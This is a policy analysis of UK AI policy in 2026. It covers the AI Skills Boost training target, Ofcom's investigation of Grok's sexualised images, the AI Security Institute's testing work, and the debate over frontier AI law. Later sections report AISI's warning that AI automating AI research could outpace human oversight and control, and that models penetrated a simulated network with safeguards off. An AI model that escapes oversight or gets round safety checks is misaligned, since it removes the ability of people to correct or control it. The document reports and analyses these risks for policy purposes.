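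Ministers did start work on protecting people who still have jobs. On the day of the July hearing, Dearden launched a consultation on technology that employers use to monitor staff or make decisions about them, with options ranging from guidance to regulation. Cantwell-Corn welcomed the chance to respond, but wanted a law on management by algorithm and a ban on apps that offer drivers different pay for the same job. New rules could give workers more say over how their employer uses AI, but would not support them after they had been made redundant.

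As work and pensions secretary in March 2025, Kendall had proposed an unemployment insurance that would pay more than Jobseeker's Allowance for a limited time to people with a record of contributions. It would have suited someone who loses a steady job to AI and needs a few months to retrain or look for another. She did not mention the proposal at Bloomberg. In the essay she published after leaving office, which Freedman quotes, she wrote that AI's effect on jobs was arguably a "more immediate and pressing concern" than the existential risks that had dominated public debate.

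## The plan to train 10 million workers in AI skills by 2030

Kendall's most practical offer to workers in her Bloomberg speech was free training. Any adult in the UK can take short online courses through the AI Skills Boost programme, and the government wants to train 10 million workers this way by 2030. By April 2026 it had counted 1.7 million completed courses, ahead of the pace it needs. But ministers have not said how many people took them, and there is little evidence that courses this short change how people work or what they earn.

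### How AI Skills Boost works

Technology companies, including Google, IBM and Microsoft, make most of the courses. Narayan told Parliament in April that the companies deliver them "at no cost to government". Learners find the courses on a government website, the AI Skills Hub, where they create an account, set up a profile and choose from a catalogue. They then usually move to the provider's own site.

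The accountancy and consulting firm PwC designed the Hub with Innovate UK. PwC UK (2026) said the catalogue had over 660 courses. In a written answer, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, who spoke for the government in the Lords, said the contract had received £4 million. The money pays for building and maintaining the site, research, publicity and help for businesses, and comes to about £60 for each of the 65,965 people who had registered by late April.

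Skills England, the government's skills agency, has checked a small part of the catalogue against a benchmark. In January, techUK, the technology industry's trade association, counted 14 benchmarked courses, about 2 per cent of the catalogue. *AI Skills Boost*, by Skills England's chair (Smith, 2026), describes the benchmark as a list of the skills people need in order to use simple AI tools at work. These include understanding the risks, writing prompts, reading trends from a dashboard and automating routine tasks.

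The shortest of these courses takes under 20 minutes and the longest about a day. Anyone who finishes one gets a virtual badge for their CV or LinkedIn profile. Enterprise Nation (2026), a network for small business owners, says a course must cover six skill areas to earn the badge. If the shortest courses cover all six, they spend just over three minutes on each. Smith says the badge confirms that learners have acquired all the foundation skills, but Skills England assessed the courses, not the learners.

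Gemini for Google Workspace, for example, is a free beginner course on the Hub that covers Google's office programs one at a time. Learners use Gemini, Google's AI assistant, to draft and summarise emails in Gmail, write in Docs, organise information in Sheets and make images for Slides. Some of what they learn, such as how to give clear instructions, applies to other tools. Much of the course is about where to find features in Google's software, so it is more useful to offices that use Google than to those that use Microsoft.

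### From 7.5 million to 10 million

Starmer set the original target of 7.5 million workers, about a fifth of the workforce, in June 2025. Kendall raised it to 10 million, nearly a third, and said at least 2 million of them should work in small and medium-sized businesses. The decision to raise it may have come late, because PwC still gave the target as 7.5 million in its press release on the day of the speech, as did the heads of Accenture and Salesforce in the government's own release.

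Officials said new partners had made the higher figure possible.

| Kind of partner | June 2025 | Added January 2026 | Added June 2026 (five of eight) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, telecoms and consulting | Accenture, Amazon, BT, Google, IBM, Intuit, Microsoft, Sage, Salesforce, SAS | Cisco, Cognizant, Pax8 | Adobe |
| Banking | Barclays | | |
| Training and education companies | | Multiverse | Pearson |
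| Business and professional bodies | | British Chambers of Commerce, CBI, Federation of Small Businesses, Institute of Directors, techUK | Enterprise Nation, ICAEW, Make UK |
| Public bodies | | Department for Education, Department for Work and Pensions, Local Government Association, NHS | |

The NHS in England employs about 1.5 million people, and councils employ well over a million more. Together they could supply most of the extra 2.5 million workers.

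Business bodies matter more for reaching small firms. In a survey of 1,320 small businesses, Enterprise Nation found that only 22 per cent of owners would go to the government for advice on technology, and that most would ask their accountant first. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, is therefore one of the more useful additions, though it describes its own AI course as training for the profession (ICAEW, 2026).

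The CBI's *AI Skills Report*, written while the target was still 7.5 million, asked the government to concentrate the scheme on harder-to-reach groups. A higher target works against that, because the cheapest way to add millions of learners is through large employers whose staff already work at computers.

### The monthly rate

Partners reported 1,001,147 completed courses between June 2025 and January 2026, or about 133,000 a month. To reach 10 million by the end of 2030, they would have needed about 153,000 a month from then on. By April the total had reached 1.7 million, so the rate since January had been at least 200,000 a month. They now need about 148,000 a month, or 189,000 if "by 2030" means by the start of that year.

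All these rates assume that each worker takes only one course. The target is to train 10 million workers, so the required rate rises quickly if workers take more than one.

| Average courses per worker | Total courses needed | Monthly rate needed, May 2026 to December 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 million | 148,000 |
| 2 | 20 million | 327,000 |
| 3 | 30 million | 505,000 |

An average of two is quite plausible because the Hub encourages learners to go beyond the foundation courses. At that average, the spring pace would fall well short of what the government needs.

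### Courses, people and skills

The government has published the number of courses delivered, but not the number of people trained or the skills they gained. Someone who takes three courses is counted three times, and a course that someone clicks through and forgets counts the same as one from which they learn a great deal. To measure skills, the government would have to test people before and after their courses, or at least ask their employers what had changed.

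The course count is also broad. The UK government's *AI Skills Boost* (2026), an explainer on the programme, shows that the count includes every AI course the original 11 partners have delivered since June 2025. These include advanced training in data science, courses for the partners' own employees, and One Big Thing, the civil service's annual training drive. Barclays staff who take an internal course therefore count towards the programme, even though it may have had nothing to do with their training. The partners supplied the figures, and the government will not break them down by company or course because it considers them commercially sensitive.

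The Hub accounts for little of the total of 1.7 million courses. About 2,000 people registered in its first seven months, while the partners were reporting their first million courses. Registrations grew quickly after the January publicity, reaching 65,965 by 24 April. Even if each of those people had completed five courses, that would be about 330,000, less than a fifth of the total.

Members of both Houses tried to find out how many people had taken courses. In March a peer asked how many users had registered and completed one, and what share came from digitally excluded groups. Lloyd gave only the number of registrations. In April an MP asked for the number of individuals, and Narayan replied that there was no time to answer before the parliamentary session ended. The question was asked again in May, and on 5 June Narayan gave the number of registrations and January's course total, and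 promised an update. Three days later Kendall announced the 1.7 million, which is still the latest official figure. On 30 November Andrew Western, answering for the Department for Work and Pensions, repeated the 10 million ambition to Parliament but gave no new count.

Counts of this kind have a bad precedent in the "skills toolkit", a website the Department for Education launched in 2020 to direct people to free online courses (Patel, 2026, *AI Skills Hub risks ‘copy and paste of past failure’*). Officials counted web hits as registrations, and some courses as complete after a user had viewed a resource for three minutes. The statistics regulator raised concerns, the department paused publication of the figures, and the site closed after two years. Sue Pember of HOLEX, a network of adult education providers, told Patel the lesson was that "take-up and outcomes matter more than headline registration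 numbers".

Counting completions is better than counting web hits, although outsiders cannot check what each company treats as a completion. Lloyd also said the government would judge value for money by surveying skills and employability, and by measuring time savings and AI use in organisations. Those results would be far more useful than another course total.

### The Open University comparison

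In January the government called AI Skills Boost the biggest targeted training programme since Harold Wilson started the Open University, which has taught adults by distance learning since 1971. Kendall repeated the comparison in June. In a November 2025 Lords debate, which Westminster Brief reproduces, a peer had suggested Wilson's example as a model for AI training.

The government's note shows that the claim rests on headcount alone. Officials compared the roughly 2 million people who had earned Open University degrees over half a century with the 10 million they hoped to train.

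The comparison looks much weaker when measured in hours of study. A British honours degree takes about 3,600 hours, so 2 million degrees take 7.2 billion hours. Ten million people taking a 20-minute course would study for about 3.3 million hours, less than 0.05 per cent of that total. If each person studied for a full seven-hour day instead, the figure would be about 1 per cent.

More than 2.5 million people opened Individual Learning Accounts, a government subsidy for adult courses, before ministers closed the scheme in 2001 because of fraud. AI Skills Boost has not yet reached that many people, and even its total number of courses is lower.

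Both the Open University and the AI skills programme let people without qualifications study at home around a job. But the Open University changed what its students could go on to do, and a short course on office software is unlikely to do that.

### Whether a short course changes work or pay

To estimate the benefits, the government assumed in its explainer that training would raise each worker's output by 1 per cent. Average output per worker is about £77,000 a year, so someone who had taken a 20-minute course would have to produce about £770 more every year. Across 10 million workers, this would add over £7.5 billion. Officials called this cautious but "highly uncertain".

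The much larger figure of up to £140 billion in the January press release is based on the OECD's projections for AI adoption across the whole economy, according to the explainer. In the middle scenario, officials assumed that AI use would grow from 5 per cent in 2024 to 19 per cent in 2030 and 47 per cent in 2034. The economy would then have achieved about 41 per cent of a ten-year productivity gain of 10.1 per cent by 2030, and that part of the gain would be worth £117 billion. The fastest scenario gives £140 billion and the slowest £55 billion. Training may help to bring about some of that adoption, but the government's own estimate for the courses is about a twentieth of the £140 billion it advertised.

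Officials cited IMF research linking AI skills in Britain to wages 7.5 to 8 per cent higher within the same occupation. This is a correlation, and people with AI skills may earn more because they are better qualified in other ways. Employers also pay extra for scarce skills, so if 10 million people had the same badge, it would be hard for any of them to earn more because of it.

The best direct test of brief training is an experiment from 2023. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues gave some consultants at Boston Consulting Group access to GPT-4, and gave some of those a short introduction to writing prompts. On tasks that suited the model, consultants with the training scored about 43 per cent higher than those without AI, and consultants with GPT-4 but no training scored about 38 per cent higher. The researchers also designed a problem that the model would tend to get wrong.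 About 84 per cent of consultants without AI solved it, compared with 70 per cent of those with AI and 60 per cent of those with AI and training. Later models are much better, but the result suggests that teaching people to prompt can make them trust the answer too much. This is a good reason to include risks in the Skills England benchmark, provided the courses spend enough time on them.

Singapore has subsidised adult training on a large scale for about a decade, and it has little evidence on short courses either. The Singapore Ministry of Education (2026) reported that 8,000 people completed its career transition programmes in information technology between June 2022 and March 2025, and 44 per cent of them found new work within six months. There is no comparison group, so it is unclear how many would have found work anyway. The ministry does not generally track job outcomes for shorter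 courses, because they are meant to help people do their current jobs better.

Skills England has supported research into what makes AI training effective. For *What Works for AI Upskilling in the UK* (2026), Nisreen Ameen of Royal Holloway, University of London, held 23 workshops with close to 150 organisations, studied ten cases and surveyed 536 people, mostly owners and managers. She found that learners engage more when training uses tasks from their jobs. Many programmes still teach particular tools instead of transferable skills, although workers increasingly need judgement and the ability to supervise AI. She acknowledges that her survey over-represents London and firms that already use AI. Her methods also provide better evidence of what employers and trainers think works than of whether trained staff become more productive.

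### The Learning and Work Institute's findings

The Learning and Work Institute, a research organisation for adult learning, published a broader assessment with the Rigby Foundation in September. *Building an AI-ready workforce* (Dent, Phipps and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI could raise output by up to £80 billion by 2035, a productivity increase of about 2.3 per cent, if the workforce has the skills to use it. The £80 billion is well below the £140 billion the government had advertised for 2030.

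The Business Quarter's *AI skills gap threatens £80bn productivity prize* (2026) reports that researchers think AI use in Britain is common but shallow. In their YouGov survey, 85 per cent of people said their organisation used AI, but only 18 per cent said it did so extensively. That share was 25 per cent in large organisations and 11 per cent in small ones. About a quarter of small organisations did not use AI, compared with 3 per cent of large ones.

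AI Skills Boost deals with only part of this problem. A free course can help a small firm that has never tried AI, but reorganising work around AI depends more on managers, whose training takes longer and costs more. The researchers therefore recommend stronger incentives for employers to invest in skills, better training for leaders, and technical qualifications that colleges can update more quickly. Woollacott (2026), in *AI skills investment could boost the UK economy by £80 billion*, reports that they also want a Skills Tax Credit. The credit would reach employers that have no contact with the programme's partners, though it would also subsidise some training that firms had already planned.

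### Vendors, fees and basic content

Pember's sharpest complaint was that the Hub could become "a marketing tool for selling high-cost courses". Patel found that about 60 per cent of the courses on it charged a fee. Other providers offered most of the paid courses, as only four of the 137 from Microsoft, Google and Amazon charged a fee. But those three companies also benefit from offering free courses, because people who learn on a company's products are more likely to go on using them. The government could reduce this advantage by requiring benchmarked courses to teach the same task on more than one company's tools.

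Pember also found the Hub hard to navigate and doubted that it would suit people with weak digital skills. She thought it unclear how the courses related to the existing national standards for digital skills. Smith answered that Skills England had worked quickly with technology companies to ensure the chosen courses had the quality businesses need. This is a fair defence of the 14 benchmarked courses, but not of the hundreds of others in the catalogue.

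Ameen's research supports the worry about access. She found that some people on low incomes have only a phone, and many AI courses do not work on phones. Training can also move too fast for older workers or assume too much prior knowledge. Women reported a lack of trainers with backgrounds like their own. A website open to everyone will tend to attract people who are already confident online, unless someone seeks out the rest.

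The criticism that the training is shallow also applies outside Britain. Matt Rosenbaum of the Conference Board, an American business research group, interviewed executives at 35 companies and surveyed nearly 1,300 workers. HCAMag's *Why your AI training plan might already be outdated* reports that he found most company training covers only the basics, such as what a language model is and how to write a clear prompt. He thinks this prepares people to use today's AI but not for the changes AI will soon make to jobs.

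Basic content is still a reasonable place to start for people who have never used a chatbot, and the government cited research that found only 21 per cent of British workers felt confident using AI at work. The weakness is in describing people who complete only this content as trained. A target for the number who go on to a second, job-specific course would be a better measure of the programme than the number who complete the first 20 minutes.

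### Workers whose jobs are at risk

Euan Blair, the founder of Multiverse, which sells AI training, called such training "the best possible insurance policy" against automation. The comparison overstates the protection, since insurance normally pays out after a loss, while AI Skills Boost offers redundant workers neither an income nor a job.

In June Kendall announced three measures that go further, though all are for people starting out. School leavers in the North West with few or no qualifications can attend a free summer AI bootcamp, and completing it guarantees them an apprenticeship. The government planned to extend the scheme across the country in 2027. A trial in the North East offers job placements to young people who are out of work and education. The third measure, the £20 million Early Careers Jobs Alliance, brings unions and employers together to redesign entry-level work, beginning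 with technology.

The guaranteed apprenticeship is the most valuable of these because it connects training to a paid job. A similar offer for people in their forties and fifties would address the critics' concerns better than raising the target for online courses, but it would cost far more per person.

### TechFirst and TechLocal

TechFirst is a separate £187 million programme, mostly for young people. It is supposed to reach 1 million of them, and Kendall said in June that 40 per cent, or 400,000 pupils, should be in the most disadvantaged schools. In November, Western said TechFirst was supporting more than 400,000 young people, including graduates. He may have been reporting progress or loosely restating the target for disadvantaged schools.

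TechLocal, the TechFirst strand that Kendall announced at Bloomberg, has £27 million over four years. When the government launched TechFirst in June 2025, it gave this strand £18 million. TechFirst's total funding has not changed, so the extra £9 million probably came from the other strands.

Businesses and training providers bid for the money in two competitions. The first pays education providers to develop AI degrees and graduate traineeships. *UK AI Skills Hub* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, gives its budget as £7.8 million. The second funds efforts to get people into technology jobs near where they live. The government expects the scheme to help employers "fill or create up to 1,000 tech jobs", which could include existing vacancies that employers might have filled anyway. If the £7.8 million comes out of the £27 million and all the jobs come from the second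 competition, each would cost about £19,000. That is much more than an online course costs, but the result is easier to check.

Kendall said she wanted TechLocal to help women in particular. The government set no target for this in the press release explaining the scheme, which did not mention women, so how many women the scheme helps will depend on which projects win and how they recruit.

Western left TechLocal out when he listed the government's skills programmes on 30 November. The clearest recent spending on women's AI training came from another source. On 3 November, the Cabinet Office's *Care workers, women returning to employment and builders* (2026) announced over £800,000 for four projects in Barnsley, including one for women returning to work. In August, the Cabinet Office's *Barnsley residents to get practical AI training to help them find work* (2026) announced two schemes that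 teach residents to use AI for job applications and interview preparation. These projects are very small compared with the target of 10 million workers, but they are designed around particular groups and the work they want to do, which is close to what Ameen recommends.

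## Safety in the speech: Grok, the AI Security Institute and advanced AI

Kendall used "safe" or "safely" three times at Bloomberg, twice in the passage on regulation and once just before she turned to jobs. She said Britain would win on AI only "if people have the confidence this technology is safe" and if the government supported them through the changes AI brings.

Kendall treated safety as a condition of adoption. People who are afraid of AI will avoid it, which would be a serious problem for a country trying to adopt it faster than the rest of the G7. The argument is sound but incomplete, because the public may trust a dangerous product or distrust a harmless one. A minister who mainly wants public confidence will worry most about visible harms. Kendall's only example was a visible one, the sexualised images that the chatbot Grok had been producing on the social network X.

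### What Grok did and how X responded

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It has an account on X, which Musk also controls, and users can publicly ask it for text and images there. In late 2025, reports emerged that people were using Grok to make sexualised pictures of real women and children without their consent, according to *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* by the law firm Simmons & Simmons. Large numbers of these pictures then spread on X.

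The online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), contacted X on Monday 5 January and gave it until that Friday to explain how it was protecting British users. Kendall demanded that the company disable the feature. X first restricted Grok's image tools on its network to paying subscribers, which Downing Street called insulting to victims. X answered by the deadline, but its answer did not satisfy Ofcom, which opened a formal investigation on 12 January.

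Ofcom is using the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires X to assess the risk that people in Britain will see illegal material, take steps to prevent it and remove such material quickly once it knows about it. X must also keep children away from pornography with effective age checks, and reassess the risks before it makes a significant change to its service. That last duty may matter most for AI, because a company should consider how people will misuse an image generator before adding it to a social network.

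Ofcom judges whether companies' systems are good enough and does not tell them to delete particular posts. If X has broken the law, Ofcom can fine it up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. X's revenue is certainly above £180 million, so the 10 per cent limit would apply. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to make internet providers block a site in Britain or to make advertisers and payment firms withdraw from it.

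By 15 January, X said it had stopped the Grok account from making intimate images of people. According to Briefly's *Ofcom continues X probe despite Grok 'nudify' fix*, X blocked Grok from editing images of real people and used geoblocking, which depends on the user's location, to stop it from generating images of people in underwear or swimwear. Ofcom welcomed the measures but kept the investigation open.

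X changed its product ten days after Ofcom first contacted it, which is fast for an American technology company under pressure from a British regulator. Kendall's share of the credit is unclear, because the backlash was international and other governments were also acting. Still, she could point to the change when she said at Bloomberg that she had "stood up to Elon Musk".

### What British law covered

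Kendall also told her audience that making such images was "against British law". This was mostly right. In 2025 Parliament had passed an offence of creating intimate images of adults without their consent, but ministers had not yet brought it into force. The notes to Ofcom's update of 3 February 2026 give the start date as 6 February, nine days after the speech.

| Conduct | Position on 28 January 2026 | From 6 February 2026 |
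|---|---|---|
| Possessing a sexual image of a child, real or AI-made | Offence | Offence |
| Sharing, or threatening to share, an intimate image of someone without consent, including an AI-made one | Offence | Offence |
| Creating such an image of an adult, or asking for one | Not yet an offence | Offence |

Most of the pictures in the scandal were posted publicly on X, which was already illegal, but making such a picture of an adult and keeping it private was not.

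The new offence applies to the person who makes or requests the image. The Act sets separate duties for companies that supply the tools, and Ofcom found a large gap in them. The Act covers services where users share material with each other, search services and services that publish pornography. A chatbot falls outside it if it interacts with only one user at a time, does not search the web and cannot produce pornography. The Act also excludes most images that a covered chatbot makes for a single user.

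The same picture could therefore fall under the Act when Grok posted it on X but not when the separate Grok app produced it for one person. Ofcom said it could not investigate the app for creating illegal images. It could only consider whether the app did enough to keep children away from pornography, which would do little to protect the woman in the picture. Ofcom had faced the same limit when it fined an AI "nudification" site for weak age checks.

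Data protection law covers some gaps in the Online Safety Act. On 3 February the Information Commissioner's Office opened its own investigation into X and xAI. It is looking at whether they used personal data lawfully in developing and running Grok, and whether they built in safeguards against harmful images.

The government had two plans for the rest. In January Kendall said ministers would ban apps designed for nudification, which would put the responsibility on suppliers. Such a ban works well against single-purpose apps, but it might not cover Grok, which has thousands of other uses. In February Starmer promised to apply the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. That would do more to close the gap, because the duties would apply whatever the tool was for.

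### The investigation in October

Ofcom had warned that investigations like this typically take months. On 14 October, nine months after the investigation began, Ofcom said it had moved on to deciding whether X had met its duties, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). It had also narrowed the case to focus on illegal content and how X handles reports and complaints, because X had fixed a problem that let some users see pornography without verifying their age.

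X's changes in January did not fully solve the problem. The News International cites findings reported by Reuters that Grok still produced sexualised images of people, even when users said those people had not consented. Ofcom disclosed new restrictions on Grok in October, which suggests the earlier ones were not enough.

X responded quickly to the threat of enforcement, but enforcement itself has been slow. If Ofcom concludes that X broke the law, it has to issue a provisional decision and let the company respond before making a final one, so any fine could come more than a year after the images appeared.

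Ofcom also tightened the rules for the wider industry. In a notice dated 9 September 2026, it warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images and deepfakes spreading on their platforms. Whether chatbots should be able to make such images at all is a separate question from how to limit their spread.

### What the AI Security Institute does

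Kendall mentioned the AI Security Institute (AISI) once, calling it a "huge advantage" for Britain. She listed it among national strengths, as a reason why Britain could be "a beacon to the world" on standards, rather than presenting it as part of making AI safe for the public.

The idea for the institute came from a meeting in Downing Street in 2023 between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports Sunak's recollection that the pace of development was surprising "even to them". He announced the institute that November at the Bletchley Park summit. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when Labour changed the name to emphasise security.

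The AI Security Institute's staff study what the most advanced models can do and how they might cause harm, for example by helping someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon. They also try to get past developers' safeguards. Developers often give them access to a model before its release, so that they can report problems early enough for developers to fix them. By January 2026 the institute had more than 100 technical staff and £240 million in funding, and had tested 30 models, a little more than one a month since its launch.

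The AI Security Institute tests whether models can break into a simulated company network. In December it reported that two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest version in five hours (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Nobody was defending the network, and the models' safeguards were off. The result shows the government what these systems can do if someone removes or gets around the safeguards, but it doesn't show that a criminal with an ordinary account could do the same to a real company.

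The institute cannot require a company to submit a model for testing, or stop it from releasing one, however badly the model does in a test. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* describes how Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, then questioned Andy Burnham about it in the Commons. Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security" from AI. A single refusal does not show that the system is breaking down, but voluntary testing gives no protection when a company refuses to take part.

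Voluntary access lets the institute see models that no British law would entitle it to see, and companies are more open with researchers who cannot punish them. But it also gives the institute a reason to avoid upsetting the companies it examines. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, told The Star that what kept her up at night was how fast the technology moves compared with the governments that have to respond.

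### What Kendall did not discuss

In her speech, Kendall did not mention people losing control of advanced AI, criminals and hostile states using the strongest models, or a law on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models).

There were reasons to leave these subjects out. She was speaking to a business audience about adoption, and she promised to say more later about Britain's role in the world. The most dangerous capabilities of 2026 had also not yet appeared. But her department already knew that AI agents were improving quickly, including at cybersecurity, as the labour market assessment it published that day showed.

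The omission also left her argument about public confidence incomplete, because a serious accident or attack involving a frontier model would damage the public's belief that AI is safe far more than a case like Grok. The Grok case concerned what one company allowed its product to do, and the government could respond because the images were public and plainly wrong. AISI exists because the dangers she did not discuss are harder to see in advance.

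### Labour's promise of a frontier AI law

Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised such a law, with "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (quoted in Ritchie, *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*). Two weeks after winning the election, the new government said in the King's Speech that it would seek to establish suitable legislation, but it did not introduce a Bill. By January 2026 ministers were no longer repeating the promise in their main AI speeches, and the King's Speech that May did not include a dedicated AI Bill.

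Ritchie argued that the case for the law had become stronger since the manifesto. In 2024 the case depended heavily on hypothetical capabilities, because the best AI systems could barely search the web on their own. By 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in software, and the chancellor had told banks to prepare for a major security event. Ritchie thought a Burnham government should keep the promise, for political as well as policy reasons.

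Pressure grew after Burnham took office. *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that in September peers called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems, including an "AI kill switch". The headline's other half of the problem is Britain's reliance on foreign technology. A minister could order British companies to stop using an American model, but services that depended on it would stop too, so the power is most useful to a country that has an alternative ready.

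Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, found that in October the government was presenting itself as a global leader on AI regulation while struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. These questions are difficult because laws on sexualised deepfakes, AI-enabled cyberattacks and losing control of AI would apply to different people at different times, and only the last would be mainly about how companies develop their models.

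In mid-October the government tabled a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is mainly about protecting essential services from attack. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. That would give ministers part of what the manifesto promised, though few people would associate the Bill's title with AI safety. The Bill was still not law at the end of November.

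### The letter of 29 November

On 29 November AISI's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to Burnham to warn him about the use of AI to build AI (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). The government published the four-page letter the next day with an explainer, the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*.

AI companies already use agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, to write code, run experiments and, in some projects, propose ideas. The institute calls this AI R&D automation. It could create a feedback loop in which better AI does more of the research and that research produces better AI. If the process no longer needed people, it would be what researchers call recursive self-improvement. People still set the priorities and judge which results are worth pursuing. The institute says progress could slow as well as speed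 up.

The directors wrote that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They believed AI could, on its current course, advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, but said they remained "highly uncertain". They wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence that these techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

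The German blog ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026) summarises the figures behind the warning:

- OpenAI says that for each day a researcher works, that person directs nearly six eight-hour days of work by AI agents, up from half a day at the start of the year.
- The agents finish almost half of OpenAI's research tasks lasting several hours without human help.
- Anthropic says AI leads 26 per cent of its research and development under human supervision, compared with less than 1 per cent in February.
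- METR, an independent testing organisation, estimates from internal company data that models are improving about twice as fast as a result.

The trend is clear, but the exact figures are uncertain. Most of the figures come from the companies, and Anthropic's 26 per cent relies on ratings by its own models. Hours of agent work measure how much the agents do, not how much of it is useful. METR's estimate is more informative because it concerns the result, but it also depends on data outsiders cannot check.

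This automation creates a problem for AISI itself, because if models improve twice as fast, testers have half as long to examine each generation before the next arrives. The institute says in its primer that faster progress could outpace efforts to measure what models can do and to develop safeguards. It also points out that as AI does more of the work, each generation has more influence over the next, so a fault that people miss in one model might persist in its successors.

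Such development happens inside the companies, often months before a product goes on sale. A model that is never released can still help build the next one. AISI's main work, testing models before release, would therefore catch some of the risk too late.

### Burnham's response

On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point". He said countries had to agree on a core principle, that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out the four guardrails he wants:

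- AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers should be open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public should be confident that AI is a force for good, with bad actors unable to misuse it.

The second and third of Burnham's four aims are the easiest to turn into rules, because an inspector can check whether a company reported an incident or let the experts in. The first describes an unsolved research problem, since the institute had just said that nobody has reliable evidence that today's techniques will keep working. In January, Kendall used "safety" to mean something close to the fourth aim alone, public confidence.

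Burnham wants the G20, the group of major economies that includes the United States and China, to adopt these principles in a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. AISI will publish proposals for international standards before the group's next meeting, in Miami. He also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs, and offered the institute's expertise to other countries and the companies. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier.

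None of this obliges companies to do anything. Burnham asked the AI companies to be transparent but did not announce a law requiring it. G20 agreements are political commitments, and the group's members find it hard to agree on AI. Britain and the United States both declined to sign the declaration at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Burnham accepted that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027, but the compact has no earlier deadline.

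Burnham had more definite plans for security at home. A cyberattack had just forced services offline at the Department for Work and Pensions, which Kendall used to run, and Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted it. He told MPs that November had seen more AI-assisted attacks than the previous six months combined. His office promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and pointed to £500 million in the October Budget for frontier AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. His office did not mention the clause on inspecting AI companies.

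### Kendall's article of 30 November

Kendall's essay "Prepare or decline" was online that morning, a few hours before the government published Burnham's statement. Its first main section, "Humans must be in control", covers a subject she had not raised at Bloomberg. Kendall wrote that AI "will never be weaker than it is now" and that some experts expect recursive self-improvement within the next few years or sooner.

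She asked the government to commit to the principle that humans will ultimately control AI. She did not want to stop AI from helping to improve AI, which she called critical to its value, but thought people should not be "taken out of the loop altogether". That is a loose standard, since one person approving the work of 1,000 agents is still in the loop but may not understand what they have done. According to ai-monitor, about 30,000 agents work at the same time on Anthropic's internal platform, far too many for people to supervise closely.

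To make the principle work, Kendall wanted more transparency about the most powerful models, independent verification of companies' safety claims, action when safety is compromised and openness about serious incidents. Her list closely matches Burnham's. She praised his plan to make Britain an "honest broker" but said the work had to begin at once, particularly when the leading companies were calling for urgent action.

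Her complaint that AI had not been a top government priority concerned the whole national effort, and most of her remedies involved investment, procurement and jobs. She was not admitting that she had neglected frontier safety as a minister. But she had left office without introducing the law her party had promised, and she now argued that such a law could not deal with the worst risks.

She wrote that national regulation alone "will not work" because the most powerful models are in the United States and China, and an AI system capable of killing people in Britain "can just as easily do it from abroad". She wanted ministers to build agreement with allies in order to achieve good, not just feel good.

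### Whether Britain should legislate alone

A week later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, took the same side. He told the BBC on 6 December, Constantin reports, that no single country could pass a law to slow or regulate frontier AI. He worried that Britain might act and then find it had "lost access to the frontier models". He did not want the law to require independent testing before release, and said that proposing rules with nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the companies and no rules.

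Britain is a fairly small market for an American AI company, so a company facing months of British checks could launch elsewhere first. British firms would then be using older models than their competitors, which would badly damage the aim of leading the G7 on adoption. Officials also fear that AISI could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator is created, leaving the government with less of the knowledge it needs to use its new legal power well.

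Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee on business and science, disagrees, arguing that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, had said a few days earlier that testing before release should become the norm, which would not necessarily make it a legal requirement. Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, wanted to go much further and pause AI training.

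The Grok case supports Byrne. X, an American company whose owner is openly hostile to British regulation, changed its product within days of Ofcom's first contact and kept operating in Britain. Ofcom's position was that companies that want to serve people in the UK must comply with UK law. But X only had to switch off one feature for some users. A frontier developer would find it harder to remove a model's ability to find security flaws, because that ability is closely tied to the model's general programming skill.

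Other governments have also legislated without waiting for a worldwide agreement. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. California passed a law the same year that requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Both governments have more leverage than Britain, since the EU is a much larger market and most of the leading American companies are in California, but their laws are still hard to reconcile with the claim that no one country could pass such a law.

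Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Parliament also has direct authority over much of its work there, including research on unreleased models. Google could move that work abroad, which would be a heavy loss for Britain, but moving thousands of researchers is harder than delaying a product launch.

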